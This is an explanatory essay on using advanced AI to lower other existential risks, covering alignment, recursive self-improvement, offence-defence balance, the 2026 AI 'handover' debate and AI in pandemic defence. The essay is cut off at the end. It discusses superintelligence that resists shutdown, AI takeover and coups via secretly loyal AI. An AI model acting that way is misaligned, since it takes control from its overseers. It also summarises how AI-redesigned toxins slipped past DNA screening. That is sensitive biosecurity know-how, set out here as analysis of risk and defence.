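# Using advanced AI to reduce other existential risks, and why it is hard to do reliably

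## Why is advanced AI called both a danger and a protection?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar candidates. A less familiar one is molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that builds objects atom by atom and could copy itself. Some of the people who rank advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the gravest existential risks also think it might protect humanity from the others.

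Advanced AI could be both a danger and a protection because the same abilities can serve either purpose. An AI able to design a vaccine within days could probably design a dangerous virus just as quickly. Which one it produces depends on its goals and on who directs it. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can settle both in advance, and keep them settled once AI systems start building other AI systems.

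### The basic terms

The usual definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) reserved the term for outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom classes a conventional world war or a decade-long Nazi-style regime as horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. A designed virus that spread silently for months and then killed nearly everyone would qualify as an existential risk, as would a future in which people survive but civilisation can never develop further. Because humanity could not recover from such an event and learn from it, Bostrom concludes that trial and error is useless for dealing with existential risks.

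*Superintelligence* means an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system that outperformed the best virologists, programmers, negotiators and military strategists in their own fields would be superintelligent. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not, because it can only play chess.

*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system tries to do and what people want or would endorse. In Bostrom's example of misalignment, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. The machine pursues the goal its designers gave it, but that goal leaves out almost everything else they cared about. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a history of the field, calls a system aligned if it behaves according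 to the values of a particular person or institution, or of humanity as a whole. By that definition, an AI that faithfully served a dictator would be aligned with the dictator, though most people presumably hope for something else.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Suppose a model writes the training code for a new model, and the new model is better at writing training code. It then builds a third, which is better again. Each new model is the *successor* of the one that built it, and each step is one generation. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, uses a stricter definition in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), applying the term only when an AI can design and develop its successor with full autonomy. The looser sense is more useful for this argument, because people could lose track of what is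 happening some time before they stop being involved.

### Risks that build up and risks run once

A *state risk* accumulates for as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Nuclear arsenals are the standard example. If the chance of an all-out nuclear war is *p* in any one year, and the years are independent, so that a year without war doesn't make the next one safer, then the chance of at least one such war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an invented figure of 0.5% a year, the chance is about 22% over fifty years and about 39% over a century. Real estimates have at times been far higher. Bostrom repeats a report that President Kennedy once put the probability of war with the Soviet Union between one in three and even. It is uncertain whether an all-out nuclear war would kill everyone, partly because its effects on the climate are poorly known, but Bostrom thinks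 this uncertainty is enough to make the risk existential.

A *transition risk* (which Bostrom later called a "step risk") is a one-off risk that the world runs by going through a change. For example, some people worried before the first atomic test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but the risk was real given what anyone knew beforehand. That risk ended with the test, whereas the nuclear arsenals built afterwards still exist.

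The arrival of the first superintelligence would be a much larger transition risk. The worst of the danger would be past if the machine's goals were good for people and stayed that way, but people might have no chance to correct bad ones. The case for AI as a protection is that humanity should accept this one transition risk to shrink the state risks that would otherwise keep adding up. The strength of that case depends on the sizes of the risks, which technologies arrive first, and whether the transition actually ends. It might not end if a superintelligence keeps building successors, because each generation brings a new chance of error.

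### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the core argument in 1965, in a passage that Burden quotes. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human ability far behind. Good expressed both the promise and the danger when he called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

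The idea remained speculative for several decades. The writer Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that an intelligence explosion might end in human extinction, while the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected it to go well. The astronomer Martin Rees placed both men "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe". Burden thinks Rees's scepticism was reasonable at the time because neither side had a formal theory or any observations to support its view.

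In a 2000 magazine article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun, called on the world to restrict and give up technologies that were too dangerous. But that same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to build advanced AI safely, because of the good it could do. The institute turned from building AI to studying how it might go wrong only later.

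The view of advanced AI as both a danger and a protection takes its name from Yudkowsky's (2008) chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky could find no major earlier work on the subject to cite, and most of the chapter tries to correct bad ways of thinking about it. One mistake is to picture intelligence as a clever professor who is hopeless with people and money. On his account, persuasion, strategy and scientific invention are all products of intelligence, and the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny on a scale that runs from amoeba to human. People who miss this will underestimate the harm AI could do them and equally underestimate the benefits, so they might "ignore our best hope of survival". Yudkowsky gives this symmetry as the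 reason for his title.

Yudkowsky's other main target is what he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, which is to assume that an AI will do something because it could. An example is the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could bake one the size of a city. He finds the same flaw in "AI could wipe us out, so we should not build it" and "AI could save millions of lives, so we should build it". Both arguments need a further premise about the AI's motives. He also refuses to predict what AIs in general will do, since the range of possible minds is so wide. He thinks the useful task is to create one particular AI whose effects people have sound reasons to expect will be good.

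Two years later the institute answered Joy directly. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that an AI smarter than humans could help to eradicate diseases and avert long-term nuclear risks. They thought these benefits, together with the advantage that AI gives to whoever has it, would make a restrictive global treaty hard to enforce. They therefore wanted to develop AI with benevolent motives that are "reliably stable under self-improvement". Stability mattered because a self-modifying AI might make a million successive changes to its own code, none of which could be allowed to have a catastrophic effect. An AI indifferent to people could endanger them without malice, because it might have other uses for the resources they need to survive.

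Their case against a treaty is only about a sentence long, and it's not clear that it settles much. Incentives to cheat make an agreement difficult, but countries have sometimes kept difficult agreements. Something close to Joy's option has since been proposed again, by an unexpected source. *Claude writes 80% of its code, calls for AI pause* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic itself called for a mechanism that would allow a global pause in AI development.

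### Two claims to judge separately

The argument for AI as a protection rests on two claims, and people who argue about it often slide from one to the other.

The *protection claim* is that a sufficiently capable and well-directed AI would lower most other existential risks. Judging this claim requires evidence from fields such as medicine, arms control and computer security about what makes a pandemic or a nuclear war hard to stop, and whether more intelligence would remove those obstacles. Some obstacles are political, and even a brilliant AI adviser would not lower the risk much if governments ignored it.

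The *target claim*, which concerns the word "well-directed", is that only a small share of the goals and dispositions a very capable AI could have would be good for people. The builders would have to hit that small target, and every later generation of successors would have to stay on it. The evidence for this claim is of a different kind, mainly theory about goals and self-modification, and experiments on how training shapes what models do.

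The best policy depends on which of the two claims someone accepts. Someone who believes the protection claim but thinks the target is large has a strong reason to hurry, since they expect most ways of building a superintelligence to turn out fine and each year of delay adds to the state risks. Someone who believes the target claim but doubts that AI could do much about pandemics or war has no reason to run the transition risk. Yudkowsky accepts both claims. He thinks AI may be the best hope, but that building it without first solving the problem of motives would probably destroy that hope along with everything else.

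How much the target claim matters also depends on what "sufficiently capable" means. If fairly modest AI tools could provide most of the protection, the claim would matter much less, because a tool that never designs a successor cannot pass goals on to one.

### How far AI had come by late 2026

When Yudkowsky wrote his chapter, an AI that helped to build its successor was a thought experiment. By 2026 the leading companies routinely used AI this way, though people still ran the process. According to Anthropic, its best model in March 2024 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. That rose to about an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours the year after. By June 2026 the average Anthropic engineer was shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, and Claude was writing 80% of the company's production code. In September the company published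 a measure that covered more of its research than code, which Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. These are all Anthropic's figures about itself, and volume of code is a poor guide to progress.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, computing budgets and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The twofold estimate is uncertain. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks,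 and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning. Still, the finding that progress has sped up seems fairly secure, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the following year.

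The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", responded within a week by moving its forecasts earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the group member with the shortest timeline gave only a 50% chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

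That is a large change in three months, and it depends heavily on the METR report, which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest influence on their revision. The forecast therefore shares that report's weaknesses and does not independently confirm it. Their simpler methods mostly extend recent trends and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They published in a hurry and said the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusion.

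Even if a forecast is wrong by several years, the question would still be practical. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable. By December, its chief science officer was arguing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, citing continuing uncertainty about alignment.

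## How could advanced AI lower risks that do not come from AI?

A man-made catastrophe usually needs several things to go wrong in a row. Someone creates a danger and releases it, other people miss it while it is still small, and then the response fails. The overall risk is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. As an invented example, suppose that over one decade there is a 20% chance that someone releases an engineered virus, a 50% chance that nobody notices it in time, and a 10% chance that the response then fails. The risk of catastrophe is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 1%. If AI halved all three chances, the risk would fall to an eighth of that, so AI could help a great deal without fully preventing failure at any step. But if AI helped attackers enough to double all three chances, the risk would rise to 8%.

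Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that an aligned superintelligence could advise people on the likely consequences of world-scale decisions, help them coordinate to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. He covers this in one sentence and doesn't explain how it would work. More intelligence directly helps only with the thinking each of these tasks requires, so a fuller answer has to separate that thinking from the rest of the work.

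### Four routes to lower risk

AI could help people prevent a danger from being created, detect it early, respond to it, or reach agreements with rivals.

Preventing dangerous weapons from being invented is the most attractive approach, because nobody then has to defend against them. An AI that understood biology or physics well enough might recognise that a line of research leads to disaster, and might find a safer way to get the same benefit. But its warning would have no legal force. Only a government can forbid the work, and if the laboratory is abroad, it has to be the government there. A good list of discoveries to avoid would also show people which weapons are worth building, so whoever runs the AI may have to withhold its findings from some of the people who most need the warning.

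Detecting threats is largely limited by labour. No agency has enough staff to check every shipping record, satellite image and order for laboratory supplies, but an AI could. Real threats are rare, however. Suppose that 10 out of 100 million laboratory orders in a year come from people building a weapon, and that an AI catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the innocent ones. It would catch nearly all of the ten but also raise about 100,000 false alarms. A better AI would make fewer mistakes and could do much of the follow-up itself, but people would still have to install the sensors and visit suspicious addresses, and they would need a legal right to see the records.

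AI would mainly help people respond to an emergency faster, and the time saved depends on how much of the delay comes from intellectual work. If a vaccine took 300 days from the first cases to mass distribution, with 60 days for design and the rest for trials and manufacturing, an AI that finished the design in an afternoon would cut the total only to about 240 days. It could also plan the trials and factories better, but volunteers' immune systems would still take just as long to react. Biodefence programmes therefore try to shorten the remaining time by preparing in advance.

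In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gives physical bottlenecks much less weight. In one scenario, a very fast AI orders proteins from existing laboratories, has them delivered by courier, and uses them to build its own rapid machinery. He estimated that this would take about a week once the AI could solve the protein folding problem, but stressed that he had only imagined the scenario. AI has been good at predicting protein structures since about 2020, and no such machinery has followed. This isn't a fair test, because he assumed a mind running a million times faster than a human one, but it does suggest that more work remains between solving the scientific problem and building the machinery than the scenario implies.

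Agreements between rivals seem to me the hardest route to judge.

Two countries may keep their weapons even when both would be safer with fewer, because each expects the other to cheat on an agreement to cut them. An AI could search through thousands of possible terms for ones that both sides prefer to the status quo, and could then check images and records for violations. But it cannot make either side trust the result, because neither country is likely to accept a verdict from its rival's AI, and it would be hard to prove that one they built together had no hidden bias.

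AI may also make agreement harder. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that even fairly modest AI can raise the risk from other sources. In one of their examples, countries see AI as an arms race, which discourages international cooperation and draws resources away from other dangers. They accept that AI could also help people devise and coordinate responses, but they don't assess which effect is larger.

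All four routes also depend on the AI arriving in time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask which problems people can safely leave for an aligned superintelligence to solve. The complications they consider include challenges that arise early and opportunities that close early. Their research group, Forethought, has proposed specific AI tools that could help sooner.

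### Attack and defence

Attackers can use AI too, so whether it makes people safer depends heavily on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how cheap and easy it is to attack compared with defending. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann define it for conventional war as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a country has spent $10 billion on its army and an invader would need to spend $30 billion to beat it, the ratio is three and the defender has the advantage. They were answering critics who said the balance had no agreed definition and could not be measured. The concept is even less precise for a virus, where the comparison is between the cost of releasing it and the cost of protecting everyone.

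Yudkowsky thinks that attack usually has the advantage, because a weapon tends to require much less sophistication than a defence against it. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox before anyone had a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. These examples mostly show that attack came first, which doesn't necessarily mean it stays easier. Vaccination eventually eradicated smallpox. But an existential risk leaves no time for the defence to catch up, so an attacker could win just by having the weapon first.

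Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine how the balance changes as both sides invest more. They use contest success functions, formulas that turn each side's investment into a probability of winning. In simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, they find that growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. Intuitively, when both armies in an invasion are small, the defender leaves gaps along a long border that the attacker can slip through, but a large enough defending army can cover the whole line.

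A toy model of the cyber case illustrates this pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *p*. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed, which has probability 1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))<sup>10</sup>. The attacker succeeds about 39% of the time when each side finds 5% of the flaws, and 94% of the time when each finds half. When each finds 99%, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time, because the defender has fixed almost every flaw.

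This result is encouraging if AI multiplies the effort of both attackers and defenders. But attackers do best at intermediate levels of effort, which the world has to pass through before reaching high ones. The result also depends on defenders being able to fix all the flaws attackers could exploit. That might be possible for software, but it is much less clear for human bodies, which also can't be protected overnight the way software can be patched.

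Something like a race between cyber attackers and defenders was already under way in late 2026. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) describes an urgent effort to fix serious flaws that AI systems had found in core internet infrastructure. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, expects other AI abilities to start similar races to use each ability for good before malicious people use it for harm.

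### If some discoveries have no defence

There may be weapons that no affordable defence can stop. Bostrom explored this possibility in 2019 with his *vulnerable world hypothesis*: at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have limited power to prevent crimes, the world has limited means of governing itself, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people who would welcome mass destruction.

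In Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration of his vulnerable world hypothesis, nuclear weapons turn out to be easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard realises that anyone could build a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might ban nuclear physics, or try to get rid of all glass, metal or electricity. Societies might split into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can put together another bomb. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this scenario in a reply titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom's hypothesis also covers discoveries that reward whichever country strikes first, and profitable processes whose side effects ruin the planet.

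If nuclear weapons were easy to make, ordinary policing would fall far short. If a million people could build one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63% a year. Police who stopped 99% of attempts would lower the risk of a successful one to about 1% a year, which still adds up to about 63% over a century. To keep the risk for the century near 1%, they would have to stop 99.99% of attempts. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a pack of cards, noting that anyone who keeps dealing will eventually turn up the ace of clubs.

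Bostrom concludes that a general ability to stabilise such a world would need much stronger preventive policing and global governance. He doesn't show that any such discovery remains to be made, and researchers can sometimes see where a line of work is heading and avoid it, which is again a form of prevention. Still, if the hypothesis is true, AI is an obvious candidate for the policing because it could watch millions of people at once.

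The most complete protection therefore requires giving an AI the most power. A system able to find and stop every would-be bomb-maker could probably also find and stop anyone who tried to switch it off. If its goals were slightly wrong, that same ability would make it very hard to correct. Yudkowsky advises designers to assume that the AI will have absolute power, and to reject any design that would hurt people under that assumption. This standard is sensible for a system that polices the world, though demanding for a tool that designs vaccines.

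### From "could" to "would"

The four routes describe what AI could do. Concluding from this that AI would do it commits Yudkowsky's giant cheesecake fallacy. His original passage, reproduced in the LessWrong wiki's *Giant cheesecake fallacy*, puts the missing premise in brackets: "(And the AI would decide to do so.)" Any argument that AI would detect plots or verify treaties because it could do so needs the same premise.

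When people stay in charge, the argument is missing a second premise, that they will choose to use AI to lower these risks. An obedient AI could verify a treaty only if its owners asked it to, and they might prefer to use it to cheat. Evidence for either premise would concern a particular system, how its developers trained it, and who gives it orders.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

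In late 2026 the AI companies began to argue in public about how much authority such systems should have. OpenAI's Dean Ball had told an audience at Harvard in October that the industry largely accepts a future in which AI takes increasing control of governments and companies. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who saw no alternative to rule by a hopefully benevolent AI once superintelligence existed. He didn't prefer that outcome, but he feared human extinction more.

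*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article from November 25, reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, which they say people should use once statistics show they are safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also defended human agency.

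The comparison with cars is weaker than it looks. Car safety statistics come from millions of journeys, and a manufacturer can recall a bad model. Nobody can collect a similar record for preventing human extinction, and if a system failed at that task even once, no one would be alive to correct it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports him saying that neither efficiency nor security justifies a society giving up legitimate government or the right to run its own affairs. He said the report he was answering had blurred the difference between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals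 of using slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its reporting.

Amodei's distinction works well for some kinds of protection and badly for others. Designing a vaccine is clearly a task, but whoever monitors everyone on Earth for signs of bomb-making is governing, even if the monitoring may look like a task. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux warns that thousands or millions of reasonable decisions to delegate could add up until no human is really deciding anything. He suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is.

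Observers disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but complains that none of the companies has a good alternative. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to use AI monitoring to keep people in control and to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. That would require limiting the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set the limit. Not building superintelligence is the only plan Mowshowitz knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad.

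### Power for a small group

Even if people stay in control of AI, a few leaders could use it to seize a country, as *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes. Today a coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. AI could weaken this check if an AI workforce were loyal to one leader, if it had secret loyalties that were hard to detect, or if only a few people had access to the most powerful systems. In a shorter post on the same work, Davidson and colleagues compare this kind of coup with an AI takeover. In both, superhuman AI seizes power, but in a takeover it does so for itself and in a coup it does so for the small group that controls it. Solving alignment would remove the danger of a takeover but not the danger of a coup.

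*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure comes from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so it is best read as one person's considered guess. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because such a leader would first have to get past a government able to stop them. The stronger global policing that Bostrom describes could weaken this kind of check unless several independent institutions shared control of the policing.

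## Can AI make engineered pandemics less likely or less deadly?

Biology is the best available test of the claim that AI can protect people from other catastrophes. Researchers have run controlled experiments on how much AI helps people trying to make a virus, and in 2026 several AI companies started programmes for the people who would have to stop one. But nearly all the careful measurement so far concerns attackers, and most of the material on defence is announcements.

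An engineered pandemic begins when someone alters a pathogen to make it more dangerous, or builds one from its genetic sequence, and it is then released, by accident or on purpose. DNA companies can help prevent this by refusing to supply the necessary DNA. If an outbreak does start, health agencies can detect it early, and masks and clean air can slow the spread while drug developers produce vaccines and treatments.

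### Screening DNA orders

A laboratory that needs a particular piece of DNA usually orders it from a company, which ships it within days. Before making it, most suppliers use software to compare the ordered sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens. IFP, a US think tank, considers synthetic DNA the most useful place to intervene, because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it and only a few companies make complex genes. IFP estimates that about 80% of commercial suppliers would have to screen their orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. Full coverage may be unnecessary as long as attackers can't tell which suppliers screen, because they would then risk being caught with every order.

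The software mostly looks for resemblance, which AI has made a less reliable guide. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and quite different sequences can fold into similar shapes. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to worry in autumn 2023 that AI design tools could rewrite a toxin so that it kept its function but the software no longer recognised it. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann generated thousands of variants of one toxin on a computer. Two large DNA suppliers helped them check the variants against existing filters, which failed to detect them.

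The full study is *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It covered about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, including toxins and proteins that help viruses infect people, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening tools caught nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

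The team treated the discovery like an unknown software flaw, telling only the people who could help fix it. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that it took ten months to go from the discovery to a patch distributed to DNA companies around the world. That is fast for an industry with no central authority, but it's a long time to leave a gap open when anyone can download the design tools that exposed it. The patched tools still missed about 3% of the variants.

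The team worked entirely on computers and never made the proteins, so the study can't show how many of the redesigned toxins would still have been toxic. Some later accounts leave out this limitation. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) wrongly cites the study as a demonstration that each redesigned protein kept its function. James Diggans, who works on biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience and co-wrote the paper, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. That is reassuring about everyday risk but less so about pandemics, because a single success could cause one.

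The patch seems to work for now. In a July 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the patched software could recognise redesigned sequences from short pieces alone. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The team also cites separate laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that the design tools tested so far may not be able to change a protein beyond recognition and keep it working.

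Wittmann and colleagues don't expect it to work forever. If future tools can design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones, software that looks for resemblance will miss them. The obvious replacement is software that predicts what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes building this in stages, beginning with toxins, and argues that it is feasible because biophysics and biochemistry greatly limit which proteins can work. No such system was ready to check real orders by mid-2026. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* expects that such a system will have to use the same kind of AI that is undermining the current software.

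The remaining gaps are legal and commercial. The UK, the US, New Zealand and the EU have put forward guidance or legislation on screening. Governments have been slow to require screening, partly because it costs money and a country that acts alone puts its companies at a disadvantage. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free automated system meant to remove that objection. In June 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and others signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening and record-keeping. The proposal is a good one, though AI companies may find it easier to support rules for DNA suppliers than rules for themselves.

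### Noticing an outbreak early

Most medical tests check for one known pathogen at a time. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as a bottle of city wastewater, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody thought to look for. Most of that material comes from people, food and harmless bacteria, and AI is well suited to picking out a few unusual fragments.

Even a modestly earlier warning helps a lot, because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every four days, a warning 20 days sooner would come when only one thirty-second as many people had caught the disease.

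Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), a joint announcement with the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs, covers detection as one of three areas. An AI agent, AlphaEvolve, improves the algorithms that laboratories use to produce and analyse metagenomic data. The companies say this makes the analysis faster, cheaper and more accurate, but give no figures. They are also exploring whether models of genomes and proteins could help identify unfamiliar pathogens.

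Such models may not be ready. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that general biological models still struggle with cases very different from their training data, particularly with predicting the effects of viral mutations. An engineered virus could easily differ this much. The same weakness hampers attackers, who would need good predictions to design something new, so fixing it would help both attackers and defenders.

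Better algorithms also need samples to analyse. Someone has to collect the wastewater, run the sequencing machines and check any suspicious results every day, even through years in which nothing happens. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls on the US to set legal requirements for how much of the country its biological monitoring must cover and how quickly it must detect a threat. It also proposes a trust fund so that the money doesn't disappear between emergencies. Neither the monitoring work nor these policies depend on a breakthrough in AI.

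### A vaccine within 100 days

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. For COVID-19, most of the time was spent after the vaccine was designed. In early 2020, scientists settled on the design of one of the first vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but Western regulators did not authorise a vaccine until that December, about eleven months later.

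To meet CEPI's goal, developers would therefore have to cut more than 200 days from trials, manufacturing and regulatory review. AI can help with this only indirectly. If developers use it to pick a vaccine candidate that works the first time, they avoid losing months to a failed trial. AI could also help researchers prepare prototype vaccines for whole families of viruses before any outbreak.

OpenAI's effort centres on GPT-Rosalind, a life-science research model it introduced in April 2026. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced sponsored access for vetted developers of biodefence tools, and wider access for selected government and allied partners. CEPI is among the organisations with access. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is examining how the model could help its scientists choose better treatment candidates, and the Johns Hopkins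 Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to screen mutant enzymes faster. These are plans, and the announcement contains no measured results.

OpenAI acknowledges the bottleneck in the action plan that followed, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). "Biology is physical," the company writes, and useful progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing and clinical systems. OpenAI also asks for measurements that separate promising demonstrations from validated progress, and says its work should be judged by outcomes such as stronger institutions and earlier warning. That is a sensible standard, but Rosalind Biodefense had not yet met it when OpenAI published the plan.

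The same applies to Google DeepMind and Isomorphic, which report more than 15 partnerships in a year and a dedicated Isomorphic unit that would use its drug-design system during an outbreak. The number of partnerships shows how active the programme is, but not whether anyone would get a treatment sooner.

The measured successes come from the start of drug development. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) mentions Anthropic's announcement that Claude had designed protein binders, which are proteins that latch onto a chosen molecule, against 14 targets. NTI describes another project, published in early 2026, whose AI-designed binders held their targets about as tightly as antibodies already used as medicines. A drug often begins with a molecule like this, but developers then have to find out whether it is safe and effective in people and build enough manufacturing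 capacity to supply them.

The Belfer Center's proposals aim to shorten the rest of the delay. Major hospitals would keep clinical-trial teams ready, with contracts agreed in advance, and a national reserve would give the government rapid access to private laboratories, computing power and factories. Faster AI design would help more if officials adopted these proposals, because trials of good candidates would no longer take months to start.

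### Masks and clean air

Even 100 days is a long time in an outbreak. If infections double every four days, they double 25 times in that period, enough in principle to turn one case into more than 33 million. Real outbreaks slow as people become immune or change their behaviour, but defenders still need measures that work before the vaccine arrives.

Masks, ventilation and air filters work without anyone knowing what the pathogen is, so a disguised or entirely new virus would gain little advantage against a good filter. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and these measures together prevented 70% of transmissions, each would infect 0.9 people on average and the outbreak would shrink.

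AI adds less to masks and air filtering than to any other defence against engineered pandemics. OpenAI's plan lists better respiratory protection and clean-air technology among the things AI may help develop, but offers no evidence that AI has done so. Most of the work is making hundreds of millions of good masks and installing filters in buildings, and it has to happen before an outbreak.

### How much AI helps attackers

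*Uplift* is the measured increase in what a person can do with AI help compared with ordinary tools. It matters because lack of knowledge has been one of the main barriers to making biological weapons, and AI models now contain a great deal of biological knowledge. On a test of practical virology troubleshooting, a leading model in 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and finds that the leading models match or exceed human experts.

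These scores are for models working alone, but an attacker would be a person using a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people using AI did on eight sets of computer-based problems related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI and working with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked under one of the two conditions.

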